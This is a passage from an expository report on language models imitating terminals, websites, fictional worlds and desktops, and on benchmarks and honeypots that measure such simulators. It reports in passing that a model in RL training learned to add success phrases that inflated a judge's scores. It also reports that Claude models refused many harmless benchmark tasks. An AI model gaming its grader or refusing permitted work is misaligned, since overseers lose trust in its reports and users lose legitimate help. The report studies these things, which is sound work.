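The imagined Assistant's sensible answers are even easier to explain. ChatGPT wrote every reply in the session, so a question about artificial intelligence would get ChatGPT's answer whichever website the user had supposedly sent it to. The same is true of the imagined Jupyter notebook of January 2023, where the user loaded one program to translate text and another to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. The translation was excellent and the judgements were right because ChatGPT could do both tasks itself, without having to recognize itself in either program.

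A user could have tested Degrave's inference by sending the same question to several addresses, including those of a rival company's chatbot and an invented bakery's customer-service chatbot. If the bakery's chatbot had also called itself Assistant and named OpenAI as its maker, the result at OpenAI's address would have been very weak evidence for his inference. A researcher with access to the hidden instructions could also have changed the name in them and checked whether the name on the page changed too. A matching change would have shown that the model was copying the name from its instructions. If the name Assistant had appeared only at OpenAI's address, and had still appeared there after the instructions were changed, Degrave would have had a better case that the model had learned a link between that address and itself.

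Even then, the link could be quite simple. A model can learn that OpenAI makes chatbots and that OpenAI made it, and put the two facts together. That would be a real inference about itself, and it would be enough for Degrave's reading, even if the model had no sense of having met itself.

### A machine inside the machine

The terminal that the imagined Assistant ran was a machine inside a machine, and on real hardware such nesting can be expensive. If an emulator needs *k* instructions to carry out one instruction of the machine it imitates, a program inside *d* nested emulators needs about

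*k*ᵈ

real instructions for each of its own. With *k* = 10 and three levels, that is a thousand.

An imagined machine avoids this overhead because its levels are only descriptions in the text. The first terminal, the website, the chatbot and the second terminal were all part of one conversation, and ChatGPT generated the inner machine's replies the same way as any others. Another level only makes the command longer and adds some punctuation.

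The punctuation can eventually become a burden if the model gets it right. JSON marks a quotation mark inside a message with a backslash, and each time someone wraps the message in another layer, the earlier backslashes need backslashes too. A quotation mark inside *d* layers needs

2ᵈ − 1

of them, so five layers require 31. LangChain's model had only one layer to handle. It answered the inner `pwd` with `/current/working/directory`, wrapped in a code block and then in JSON, with the line breaks written correctly as `\n`. The formatting was right, but the directory was an obvious placeholder.

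Because everything is in one transcript, there is also no barrier between the machines. If Degrave's outer machine had been real, a chatbot on a distant server couldn't have read its files. In ChatGPT's version, those files were in the same text that the model read when it answered for the inner machine. To keep the two apart, ChatGPT had to track which machine each file belonged to and leave out anything the inner one couldn't have accessed.

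To test whether the model keeps the two machines' files separate, the user could create `/tmp/secret` on the outer machine with a random phrase in it, then ask the inner machine to display `/tmp/secret`. The inner machine should report that no such file exists. If it prints the phrase, the model has mixed up files that would be separate on a real network. The user could also create a file on the inner machine and look for it on the outer one.

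A model could pass this test without keeping track of the machines, because "No such file or directory" is a common reply to any request for a file. The test would be harder if both machines had a `/tmp/secret` with different contents and the user kept switching between them, because the model would have to match the contents to the right machine. Tang and colleagues found that two boxes containing the same object were enough to confuse CodeLlama-13B, so older models would probably have had trouble with this version.

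Degrave ended his session when the inner terminal appeared, without checking any files. LangChain's inner machine gave a different directory from the outer one, but this is weak evidence of isolation, because the outer machine's files and directory had already dropped out of the shortened prompt and the model couldn't have copied them into the inner one. A programmer can enforce isolation in much the same way, by giving the inner machine a separate conversation that never includes the outer machine's text.

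The notebook user nested more levels than Degrave did. He loaded a model called GPT inside the imaginary notebook, had that model run the same software with another GPT inside, and finally asked GPT to create a notebook within the notebook. He reported that it worked, but he didn't check whether a variable from one level was visible in another.

His experiment does show a different kind of leak. The GPT models downloadable through that software at the time, such as GPT-2, were far weaker than ChatGPT. Asked to act as a notebook, a real one would probably have produced rambling text. The imaginary GPT complied because ChatGPT was writing its replies and didn't reproduce the weaker model's limits.

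## WebSim and WorldSim: imagined websites and universes

The web pages on ChatGPT's imagined internet were short pieces of text, and users had to type a command to open each one. WebSim, which appeared in spring 2024, displays imagined pages in a graphical browser. A user enters any web address, whether or not the site exists, and a language model writes the page. WorldSim, which inspired WebSim, came out a few weeks earlier. It has a command line, like the ChatGPT virtual machine, but its commands create a fictional universe and move it forward in time.

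### How WebSim makes a page

Before WebSim, Parrott's *Web98* (2023) presented a "fantasy internet simulator" that loaded a page for any address or search. Latent Space's *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024), a podcast episode with talks by the makers of WebSim and WorldSim, describes WebSim as the product of a one-day hackathon. South Park Commons' *Websim*, an entry in a start-up community's directory, lists the founders as Sean Lee, Rob Haisfield and Max Bittker. Haisfield told an audience in April 2024 that they had wondered what would happen if they simulated a world in a browser instead of a command line. He said that no address in this browser gives a "page not found" error.

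hourianto (2024), in *Current prompts for WebSim (as of July 13, 2024)*, sets out what WebSim sent to the model at that time. The transcript began with written instructions and one worked example, a request for WebSim's home page followed by the code of that page. When the user typed an address, WebSim added a short message giving the type of action and the target. The type was usually `GET`, the word real browsers use to ask a server for a page. If the user typed plain English instead, the message had a different type and contained the user's words.

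The model then wrote the whole page in the languages real websites use: HTML for the text and structure, CSS for the colours and layout, and sometimes JavaScript for behaviour, such as responding to a button click. The user's browser displayed the result. The model also made up the addresses that the page linked to, and clicking a link sent its address to the model as the next request. The earlier pages stayed in the transcript, so the new page could continue from them.

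This loop works like a terminal session, with addresses instead of commands and pages instead of outputs, but pages take up many more tokens. hourianto measured a first request at 6,814 tokens, before the model had written anything for the user. McKee and Noever put early ChatGPT's entire context window at 8,000 tokens.

The GitHub user tmc posted a version of the instructions that requires every link to contain a full address, because the common placeholder `#` would only return the user to the same page. Forms must add the user's input to the next address so that the model can read it. This version also tells the model to draw pictures in CSS. By July 2024, the model could instead describe an image in words, and WebSim passed the description to an image generator.

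The model's instructions are to keep the imagined internet "internally coherent". They don't require accuracy, and one suggestion is to consider how history might look different if the site existed.

### The browser really runs the program

In WebSim, the model writes the program and an ordinary browser executes it, whereas in the 2022 terminal ChatGPT made up both the program and its output.

In Tom's Guide's *Meet Websim*, a reviewer asked for Missile Command, a 1980 arcade game in which the player defends a row of cities from missiles. WebSim produced a playable version within seconds. Further prompts added restart buttons, a high-score box and eventually a desert landscape with 3D buildings. During play, the browser moves the missiles and keeps score without the model, and it adds correctly as long as the code is right. By contrast, when Ars Technica's reporters fought their troll, ChatGPT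 had to produce each new hit-point total as text.

Running code can also fail in ways that imagined output can't. An imagined terminal only provides text that looks like a terminal's output, but a drawing program also has to work. Haisfield showed a WebSim version of Figma, a program for designing screens. At first it couldn't do anything, and rectangles drawn on it disappeared. A user named Neil then asked for a working canvas and familiar drawing tools, and ended up with a Windows 95-style Figma that could draw and save an image file.

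The browser also connects the page to the real computer. An audience member had seen a WebSim page request permission to use the motion sensor, and Haisfield confirmed that pages could request this access once WebSim allowed them to run scripts. He had made his slides in WebSim by telling it to use reveal.js, a real presentation library, and the model had supplied the library's correct web address. The address had to be correct even though the site was invented, because he would have had no slides otherwise.

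Websites often depend on a program on the company's server that answers requests from the page. WebSim used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to simulate that program. When a page's code sent a request, the model received it along with the page's HTML and wrote a reply in the format the code expected. A chatbot on an invented site could therefore hold a conversation, although the site had no server program.

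This arrangement puts the state of an imagined website in several places:

| Information | Where it is | Can the model use it for the next page? |
|---|---|---|
| Text and code of an earlier page | The transcript | Yes, while it fits in the context window |
| Words typed into a form | The next address | Yes |
| Score in a running game | The browser's memory | Only if the page's code sends it |
| A page saved under a shared link | WebSim's server | Yes, if the user starts from that page |

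Suppose a player scores 12,000 points in Missile Command and then follows a link to a hall of fame. The model has the game's code in its transcript, but the code doesn't contain the score. Unless the link includes the score, the model has to make one up. ChatGPT's terminal didn't have this problem, because everything that happened on the imagined machine was in the text.

### What people built with it

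Kinlan, who leads developer relations for Google's Chrome browser, describes in *I spent an evening on a fictitious web* how he first visited a WebSim version of his own website. He then cloned a time-zone website because he needed to arrange a meeting between New York and Mountain View, and made a globe showing the populations of major cities. These pages can be factually wrong even if they agree with the rest of the imagined web. New York and Mountain View are three hours apart, and a page that gave any other difference would be useless for planning a meeting.

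Haisfield preferred pages that had no real counterpart. He visited the Wikipedia of a universe in which octopuses had become intelligent instead of humans, and looked up how they interact with computers. He would also add a phrase such as "secrets revealed" to the end of an address, then switch between the normal and secret versions of the page. WebSim's model interprets whatever the user adds, whereas a real site responds to such additions only if a programmer has written code for them. When Haisfield set the year to 2035 for OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models, he got a list of the models it would offer then.

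Many pages mixed real and invented things. Latent Space's host saw a demonstration of a simulated Gmail account for Elon Musk, with examples of emails it might contain. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher interviewed in the same episode, liked WebSim's imitation of a site that shows AI-generated photographs of cats. Claude couldn't make a photograph, so it drew a large square with a face, yet the page described the cat as hyperrealistic. Bach called the drawing creative but suggested that Claude might have copied the description from similar websites, where it would fit.

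A page's contents aren't settled until someone opens it, as with an unopened file on an imagined disk. WebSim also ran Claude with its usual randomness, so two people who entered the same address got different pages. Haisfield told his audience they would need a shared link to see the page he was showing. The link loaded the HTML that WebSim had saved, and anyone who opened it could ask for changes.

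The early instructions address the model as "Opus", the largest version of Claude 3. BGR's *Mind-Blowing AI Instantly Makes Artificial Web Pages From Anything You Type* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet later became the default and that users could switch to OpenAI's GPT-4o. WebSim's purpose also shifted, and the wandering from link to link that Haisfield had shown became less prominent. By August 2024, *How to use Websim* (2024) introduced WebSim as a website builder and recommended it for prototypes, though it still mentioned the "hallucinated" internet. Product Hunt's *websim.ai* describes a place to build interactive projects and remix other people's.

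Kinlan later built Fauxmium, a browser for that kind of wandering. Kinlan describes it as a real copy of Chrome that sends every request for a page or image to a program on the user's computer, which has a model generate the reply.

### WorldSim's universe on a command line

Nous Research, an AI company, made WorldSim with Claude 3. The company dates the original prompt to 15 March 2024 and the WorldSim program to 23 March. Karan Malhotra of Nous demonstrated WorldSim that spring. He had found it easier to move Claude 3 than GPT-4 out of its usual role as a helpful assistant, which let him treat Claude 3 as a simulator.

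The demonstration began much like Degrave's. Malhotra looked through an imagined computer and found the usual folders, such as documents and downloads. He then said there should be a folder of companies, and it contained Apple, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Claude then opened the Anthropic folder and a classified folder inside it. Malhotra said he hadn't asked for some of these commands. LangChain's model had also typed a `pwd` for its user, but in WorldSim the extra commands advanced the story.

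One of the files was `worldsim.exe`. When Malhotra ran it, it displayed a welcome message for the Anthropic World Simulator and a list of commands for creating, changing and destroying things. Someone had told him online that the `.exe` ending was wrong for this kind of shell because it belongs to Windows. He replied that it worked. The critic was right about real computers, but players didn't need the shell to match one.

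Claude had invented the simulator's commands during a session. Malhotra said he published his version so that other people could use the same commands, because a fresh attempt would probably produce a different simulator. People installed WorldSim by giving Claude the saved transcript, which already contained the program, so the transcript was in effect the software.

Malhotra had WorldSim create a universe and then, as an example for his audience, Twitter. Because he hadn't specified when Twitter should begin, it began with the universe. Humans appeared after 100,000 steps, started out in caves and joined the site, and somebody posted the first tweet. By his count, Twitter had then existed for 4.5 billion years. This is absurd but consistent with the earlier transcript. The figure is close to the age of the Earth, while the real universe is about 13.8 billion years old, but either age is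 acceptable in an invented universe.

### Why a story works in a shell

*WorldSim Command Index* shows how the commands divide the work between the user and the model. `time advance` moves the simulation forward by a specified period, such as 500 years, and `event trigger` causes an event, such as a natural disaster or a technological breakthrough. The user decides what happens and when, and the model works out the consequences. In ordinary prose, the model would also have to judge how much time to cover and when to stop for the user's next decision.

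Other commands make the model write down the state of the world. `report generate` produces a population or environmental report on a region, and `data export` outputs the simulation's data in a format such as JSON. A conventional program would read stored values to carry out these commands, but WorldSim has no such values apart from the text, so the model can make up the facts in a report as it writes them.

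Folders and files organise a story in a similar way. tmc's *worldsim* (2024) is a small program for starting a similar session. In its sample, `ls` lists folders for classified data, experiment logs and research papers, along with a `README.txt` that introduces a "reality simulator". Each name hints at something to read, and the user picks the next scene by opening a file or folder. ChatGPT had filled home directories with Music and Pictures because those names are common in logs. A secret laboratory's directory needs different names, and the model was trained on plenty of fiction about such places.

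Users don't have to learn the official commands, because no program checks them. Latent Space describes users navigating WorldSim with commands they make up. Malhotra made the users of his imaginary Twitter "queryable" and then asked about Elon Musk, warning the audience not to expect the numbers to be right. Numbers about Musk can be checked because he exists, but nothing outside the transcript could confirm or refute the date of the first tweet in Malhotra's universe.

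Kocakir and Ugurdag's set of secrets that still fit every answer makes this more exact. For WorldSim, the set contains every possible universe that fits the outputs so far, and the session is coherent as long as at least one remains. Fidelity requires a particular original, chosen independently of the model, to compare the outputs with, such as the real world or a specified Linux machine. Malhotra's universe has no original, so WorldSim's description of it can't be accurate or inaccurate.

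A user can still test coherence strictly. If the user sets the clock to 1 January 2100 and advances it by 50 years, `time show` has to print 1 January 2150. If a report lists a city's population as eight million and a plague then kills half of the people, a second report right after the plague can't still list eight million.

Bach's account suggests that such tests might fail after a dramatic change. He said that WorldSim and WebSim make up much of their state on the spot, and that after such a change they present something newly invented as if it had followed from what came before. The new scene may lack details that should have survived the change. Bach was describing what he observed in use, and he gave no count of how often this happens.

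### Two dates for one society

These failures are easy to find on Halupedia, an online encyclopedia of invented subjects, because the site keeps its pages and anyone can compare them. A language model writes the entries on demand. OECD's *AI-Powered Halupedia Generates Fabricated Encyclopedia Entries, Raising Misinformation Risks* (2026) names Bartłomiej Strama as the creator and lists the site in a database of AI incidents and hazards. Slashdot's *An Entire Wikipedia That's 100% AI Hallucinations* repeats his figure of more than 150,000 users in the first week.

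gojomo, a forum user, posted the instructions that Halupedia gives its model. They forbid real-world facts. If someone requests an article on the Opel Vectra, a car, the model has to turn it into something else, such as a carnivorous fungus or a medieval tax law. An accurate article would be a failure, so fidelity here is something to avoid. The articles must still agree with each other.

To achieve this, Strama had the model plan ahead. An article of 350 to 650 words should contain 20 to 40 links, each with a hidden note of 10 to 25 words on what the linked article's subject is, when it existed and how it relates to the current article. When somebody first opens the linked article, Halupedia collects the notes that point to it and gives them to the model as established fact. It then stores the finished article permanently, according to the project description reproduced in H2O's *Halupedia*.

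Landymore, in *A Deranged New Wikipedia Clone Is Made Entirely of Surreal AI Hallucinations*, found a contradiction between two of the site's articles. The article on the Great Pigeon Census of 1887 says the Royal Society for Avian Enumeration dissolved in 1891, but the society's own article says it disbanded in 1927.

This could have happened in several ways. The note may have left out the date, since it had at most 25 words. The model may have received the date and ignored it. Or someone may have opened the society's article first, before the census article's notes existed. Landymore doesn't report which article came first, so we can't tell whether the model had no note or failed to follow one.

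The method can also produce contradictions that better notes wouldn't prevent. Suppose two articles mention the same unwritten treaty, and one note dates it to 1719 while the other dates it to 1804. Neither article's writer saw the other's note, because the method passes an article's notes only to the pages it links to. When a reader opens the treaty's page, the model receives both dates as established fact and can't write a page consistent with both. A user in the FreeBSD forum thread *funny and scary at the same time* noticed that a new page seemed to agree with the page that linked to it, but that new entries weren't consistent with the existing ones in general.

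A Slashdot reader found a subtler example. One article said that the Plinth Squid "appears to subsist on a diet of pure conjecture", while the squid's own article said it presumably ate small deep-sea organisms. Another reader replied that a missing article must define "pure conjecture" as small deep-sea organisms. In fiction, another invented fact can often repair a contradiction like this, but in a file system it can't make a nine-byte file ten bytes long. The avian society, for example, might have dissolved in 1891, re-formed, and disbanded again in 1927.

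Users suggested more systematic repairs. One proposed a shared memory organised by people, topics and periods. gojomo suggested a background process that would take two related articles, remove their contradictions and link them to each other. Repeating this many times would bring the encyclopedia closer to one shared history. Strama found a shared memory interesting but doubted that it would be easy to make one that was both cheap and effective.

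Cost is a problem for any site that generates its pages. On the Web of Babel, an imagined web from 2026, each page costs between 1 and 25 cents to generate, so a thousand new pages cost $10 to $250. Storing pages saves money on repeat visits and keeps them the same, but it also preserves their mistakes.

### Keeping the facts in ordinary code

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, take more of the work away from the model. Conventional code holds the facts and rules of their worlds, and the language model mostly writes descriptions. If *P*ₜ is the state held by the code at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the user's action and *D* is the description, the system works in this order:

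*P*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*P*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

*D*ₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | *P*ₜ₊₁)

The function *f* is ordinary code, so the same state and action always give the same new state. π is the language model, which draws a description at random according to its probabilities. If a door is locked, the code stops the player from going through it, whatever the model writes.

The second equation also shows how details can get lost, since each new description depends on the code's state but not on earlier descriptions. If the model describes an innkeeper with a glass eye and the code doesn't save that detail, the model won't have it when writing the next description.

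The model has to fill in a fixed form. In a space-travel demonstration, for instance, the form for a planet has fields for its type of landscape and its hazards. The code can reject a reply with a missing field, but it can't check whether two pieces of prose agree.

In the card game AI Spire, the player can ask for a new card in plain English, and the model returns a name, a description and codes for the card's effects. The game's code carries out the effects, so hit points and turns stay correct. But the description may not match the effect codes. A card could still be in a valid format if its description said it dealt 7 points of damage and its codes specified 5.

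The researchers also want a place to look the same when a player returns to it, without storing every place in a database. They convert its coordinates into a number called a hash, which is always the same for the same coordinates. This number serves as the seed for the model's random choices. In their notation, adapted here,

*D*ₜ = *D*ₜ₊ₖ if the player is at the same location at times *t* and *t* + *k*

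This works well for the layout of a galaxy, which code generates, but it is less reliable for text. A seed reproduces a description only if the prompt, the model and the software that runs it all stay the same, and a company that provides a model over the internet can change the last two at any time. The space-travel demonstration also saves generated text in files, which protects the text from such changes. The equation is also too strong if taken literally, because the description of a forest should change if a player burns the forest down and comes back later.

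AI Alchemy, a game in which grains of different materials fall and react, has a simpler way to settle facts. When two materials first touch and the code has no rule for them, the model invents a result, which the code saves as the rule. In one series of results, life and fire made ash, ash and water made nutrient mud, and mud and life made more life. An imagined terminal also fixes a fact when it first prints one, but the model then has to retrieve that fact from a long transcript, while AI Alchemy's code looks up the saved rule.

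Code can't make a world accurate if the facts in it are wrong. Feng and colleagues' travel atlas covers the real Earth, and they report that a point near Nairobi "correctly triggers" a theme called desert-bloom. Nairobi lies in green highlands, so the theme is an odd choice, even if everything on the page fits it. The paper demonstrates its worlds but doesn't measure how often they contradict themselves.

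The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes this approach from projects in which a language model writes the world's code. In Web World Models, the world is a running piece of software. WebSim falls in between. Each page runs real software, but the model writes a new program for every address, and the transcript is the main connection between these programs.

### Screens generated as they are used

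Anthropic applied the idea to a whole desktop in Imagine with Claude, which it opened on 29 September 2025 as a five-day preview for some subscribers. Users saw a desktop with windows, and Claude generated the software as they used it, with no functions written in advance. When a user clicked a button, Claude had to work out what the button should do and change the interface to match. Because no finished program ran behind the windows, a setting could last only as part of the conversation or of the interface Claude had already made. Anthropic presented the preview as a demonstration and gave no figures for how consistent it was.

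Google described a similar prototype in June 2025, built on its fast model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For each new screen, the model received a fixed set of design rules and a structured description of the user's latest click. It could also receive a record of recent clicks, so that the screen could reflect earlier actions. The prototype displayed the HTML while the model was still writing it, which made the wait seem shorter.

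By default, a user who closed a folder and opened it again might find different files. Google's developers added an option to save the screens from the current session, linked by how the user had moved between them. When the user returned to a screen, the system showed the saved version instead of having the model generate a new one, which guarantees that an unchanged folder looks the same. But if the user deletes a file from another window, the saved screen will still show it until the system replaces that screen. A real operating system doesn't have this problem, because every window reads the same disk. Google's account of the prototype includes no consistency scores.

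NeuralOS, which Rivard, Sun and colleagues presented in 2025, predicts the next image of the screen from the user's mouse movements, clicks and key presses, without writing code or text. One network represents the computer's state as a list of numbers and updates it at each step. A second network, which works like an image generator, turns those numbers into a picture. The researchers trained the system on recordings of a real Ubuntu desktop, so they can measure how closely its predictions match the real screen.

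The images are small, at 512 by 384 pixels. NeuralOS placed the mouse pointer accurately, with an average error of 1.6 pixels horizontally and 1.4 vertically. It had more trouble with larger changes, such as opening a program. The researchers sorted screens into 73 groups, and after such changes the predicted screen fell into the same group as the real one in 37.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% for always predicting the most common group. Some mismatches may be differences in timing, since a real program doesn't always take equally long to open.

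NeuralOS was particularly weak at handling typing. A language model can copy a file name from its transcript, which holds every letter. NeuralOS has to preserve the name in its list of numbers and then draw it legibly, so a small error can change a letter. People can also search a transcript for file names, but they can't read them from the list of numbers.

*Code World Model* (2026), which is unrelated to Meta's model of that name, keeps the pictures but moves the world's state back into code. A coding agent works out the consequences of the user's actions and writes code that updates the world, and a video model draws the result. If the agent's code opens a door, the door stays open in the program's memory even if the video model draws it badly. The agent can also change the rules while the world is running, which Feng and colleagues' fixed code doesn't allow.

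## How closely imagined computers match real ones

To test how closely an imagined computer matches a real one, researchers run a command on a real machine, have a model predict the output, and compare the two. But real machines print many things that a model has no way to determine. A model can work out from the command `echo hello` that the output must be `hello`, but the version number of the C compiler `gcc` depends on what somebody installed, and a new program's process number depends on what the operating system assigns. Requiring all of these to match exactly would penalize models for failing to guess, while accepting any plausible output would miss errors such as a ten-byte file that should have had nine bytes.

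*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a benchmark designed to avoid both problems. The Qwen Team released it, under the name AgentWorldBench, in June 2026 together with its language world models. The instructions for the judge divide the content of an output into three classes:

| Class | Examples | What the judge requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic content | `echo` output, file contents, results of calculations | An exact match |
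| Pre-existing content | Installed software versions, files the session didn't create | The right format and a plausible value |
| Runtime metadata | Process numbers, times, memory addresses | The right format and a value in the valid range |

The judge strictly checks only deterministic content against the real output. For everything else, it accepts anything a real machine might have printed, so a simulated process number of 42731 is acceptable even though the real one was 18204.

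The judge is itself a language model, GPT-5.2. It sees the real output next to the predicted one and gives five marks from 1 to 5:

- Format: does the output follow the conventions of a terminal, such as the form of the shell prompt?
- Factuality: are the file contents, results and other stated facts correct?
- Consistency: does the output agree with itself and with earlier turns?
- Realism: does it resemble the real environment in style and behaviour, with believable values?
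- Quality: is it as complete and concise as the real output?

If *m* is the average of the five marks, the score is

100 × (*m* − 1) / 4

A score of 59 therefore means an average mark of about 3.4 out of 5, not that 59% of the outputs were right.

### Scores on real sessions

AgentWorldBench has 2,170 samples from sessions in which AI agents worked in real environments. About a sixth come from terminals. The rest cover software projects, web search, calls to outside tools, and text descriptions of Android, browser and desktop screens. A model gets the real session up to some point, along with the agent's next action, and predicts the environment's response. Because the history is always real, a mistake in one prediction can't affect the next, unlike in a session such as Degrave's.

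| Model | Terminal | Search | All seven areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.18 | 35.14 | 56.59 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.73 | 37.82 | 58.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.51 | 29.30 | 57.80 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.30 | 30.81 | 54.74 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 53.96 | 36.69 | 56.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.69 | 37.26 | 58.25 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 46.13 | 25.98 | 47.73 |

No model did well at imitating a search engine, where the best score was 37.82.

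The team also had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark the same predictions. Gemini gave the highest marks and GPT-5.2 the lowest, but all three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. They also all scored format and consistency highest and factuality lowest. In a later test in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.2 for format and 65.2 for consistency on the terminal samples, but 41.7 for factuality. Consistency is close to what this report calls coherence, and factuality is the closest of the five criteria to fidelity, so even a recent model is much better at staying consistent with the session than at getting the facts right.

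### Training a model to imitate environments

The Qwen Team trained its simulators in three stages, using more than ten million recorded interactions. The models first learned to predict environments' responses as ordinary text. Many of these responses teach little because they mostly repeat the command, so the team used only 5% of the text in the most repetitive ones. The models then learned to reason before answering, using about 7,000 examples. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, they made their own predictions, and training made the kinds that earned high rewards more likely. Nine tenths of the reward came from a judge using the five marks, and one tenth from programs that checked particular facts.

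A model can learn to get higher scores from such a judge without becoming a better simulator. During training, the model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its imagined outputs. Real terminals don't print such phrases, but the judge gave these outputs higher marks. The team responded by using programs to check deterministic content for exact matches, which the added phrases could not influence. It also tried rewarding outputs that a judge took for real ones, but that training barely worked because the judge's choice was close to arbitrary when a prediction was almost identical to the real output.

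Dedicated training raised the smaller model's overall score from 47.73 to 56.39 and the larger model's from 54.74 to 58.71. On terminals alone, the gains were 7.8 and 2.4 points. Part of the improvement may come from learning what the judge rewards, because the benchmark uses the same five criteria as the training.

A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. The team used reinforcement learning to train a model on terminal sessions only, starting from a model without simulator training. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its scores also rose in areas it hadn't practised: from 52.0 to 63.5 on software projects, from 20.2 to 32.0 on search and from 53.5 to 58.5 on tools. The team concludes that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. But terminal sessions contain little about what a search engine would return, and the gains in other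 areas appeared within the first ten training steps. The model may also have learned more general habits, such as how much detail to give and how closely to follow the format of earlier turns.

### Newer models and stricter marking

Published AgentWorldBench scores exist for only a few newer models. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 60.65 on the terminal samples with the benchmark's ordinary prompt, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's score in June. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.76. Progress on this measure has been slow, even though models have quickly become better at using terminals.

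In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tested models released up to September 2026 and marked them more strictly. In each of the 1,632 tasks, a model sees a long interaction and one further action, and must predict the response. The researchers obtained the correct response by executing that action. The environments include shells, databases, business software and games. An answer passes only if the whole response is right, apart from harmless differences such as the order of labelled fields. GPT-6 Astra passed 49.57% of the tasks, and Grok 4.6, in second place, passed 28.13%. On 631 tasks, every model failed.

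The specialized simulator Qwen-AgentWorld-35B passed 14.46% of the tasks and came fifteenth out of twenty. The researchers didn't test the model it was built from, so this result doesn't show whether its training helped. The researchers work for Patronus AI, whose own simulator came nineteenth. Some Claude models scored low because their safeguards against cyberattacks blocked many harmless tasks, and each refusal counted as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 tasks and passed about 45% of the ones it answered, though these may have been easier than the rest.

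In one of the business tasks, a hidden number determined who could approve a request. It changed 49 times over 720 turns, and the environment never printed it. GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out that it was 89. Grok 4.6 got 262 and applied every rule correctly to that number, so its conclusions were consistent with each other but wrong. ChatGPT had earlier done something similar on a smaller scale when it printed "go veeeeely" and then showed a source file that matched.

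On average, models passed 43.49% of tasks in which the action changed nothing, but only 5.10% of those in which it affected things it didn't name. This gap may reflect the format of the tasks rather than a specific weakness in following consequences. Almost all the tasks in the second group were long audits like the one with the hidden number, which require long answers and fail if one value is wrong. Models passed 51.88% of the 24 tasks in that group where the researchers had measured the effects directly instead of assuming them.

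*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) removed the memory problem by giving each model the complete current state and the code of the tool about to run. The model had to predict both the tool's message and the new state. When the action changed nothing, seven models with reasoning switched off got the state right in 97 to 100% of cases. When it changed one or two stored values, DeepSeek-V3.2 got the message right 80% of the time but the state only 22%. With three to six changes, it got the message right 76.5% of the time and the state 8.5%.

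Someone reading only the messages would have seen few of these errors. Some weren't really the model's fault, because the test required every stored value to match exactly, and a tool may store the current time, which the model can't know. AgentWorldBench would class such a value as runtime metadata and accept any valid time.

### Decoys for intruders

Imagined terminals have an older use in computer security. A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts intruders so that defenders can study what they do. A real system makes convincing bait, but it is costly to run and dangerous if an intruder takes it over. A common alternative is Cowrie, a program that imitates a Linux shell. *LLMHoney* (2025) describes it as working from fixed responses and a predefined file system, so it can do little when an intruder tries something its developers didn't anticipate.

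McKee and Noever made their imagined terminals in January 2023 to show that ChatGPT could serve as a more flexible decoy. An early working system, shelLM, sent each command to GPT-3.5 along with the full session history. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, shelLM's developers soon ran into slow replies and a context window that might be too small. They had security experts judge shelLM's answers one command at a time, which can miss contradictions between answers.

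In *ReconPotBench*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such decoys remain convincing over several commands. They wrote 1,032 chains of three commands that an intruder might use to explore a machine, and ran them on a real Linux computer. Each chain moves from the network to software to hardware. One chain shows the addresses of the wireless card `wlan0`, then its settings, then its driver.

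A language model compared each output with the real one in meaning, type of information and form, and marked it as authentic or not. It also checked each chain for contradictions and rated the chain's usefulness to an intruder from 0 to 5.

| System | Authentic outputs | Fully consistent chains | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.30 | 0.16 | 2.94 |
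| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 3.24 |
| SecGPT-1.5B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.07 | 2.56 |

The best models produced authentic output for only 30% of commands. Between 7% and 21% of the language models' chains were fully consistent, compared with 45% of Cowrie's.

Cowrie has an advantage here because a program that reveals little has few chances to contradict itself. The same seems true of the language models. SecGPT-1.5B, the most consistent of them, had one of the lowest scores for usefulness, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, which came second for consistency, was almost as useless to an intruder as Cowrie. The researchers left out chains that mentioned no specific address, program or device, so they may have calculated Cowrie's figure from a different set of chains.

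The test also disadvantages language models in ways that a working decoy could avoid. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, which told it to act as a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. The authentic answers came from one machine that the models had never been shown. If that machine returned no result for a command, a model could be marked wrong for inventing a reasonable one.

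The commands were also fixed in advance, so they couldn't adapt to the machine a model had imagined. For example, a model's first reply might mention only a wired network card. A real intruder would then ask about that card, but the next command might be for the settings of `wlan0`, a wireless one. The model can print settings for a card that its machine didn't seem to have, or it can report an error that the real machine didn't give, and it risks losing a mark either way.

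None of the language-model systems kept a separate record of the imagined machine, so each had to reconstruct the machine from the transcript. This probably matters most for network details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fully consistent in 30% of chains about which program was using a connection, but in only 1% of chains about neighbouring devices.

Authenticity fell from 0.36 on the first command to 0.19 on the third. The third command always concerned hardware, which is difficult to guess at any point, so the drop may not mean that imagined machines become less authentic as a session goes on. Three commands also make a very short session.

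### Recorded sessions and a stored state

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* tests whether a model imitates a machine better when it has records from that machine. Its system, Trace2Env, needs no further training and doesn't run the original environment. A model first turns recorded sessions into a reference work called a worldbook, which contains the possible actions, examples of their output, and rules the model inferred from those examples. The terminal worldbook was made from 20 sessions.

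During a simulation, Trace2Env also stores the current state and a history of the session. For each command, the model looks up what it needs and proposes an output together with changes to the state. An ordinary program then checks the proposal:

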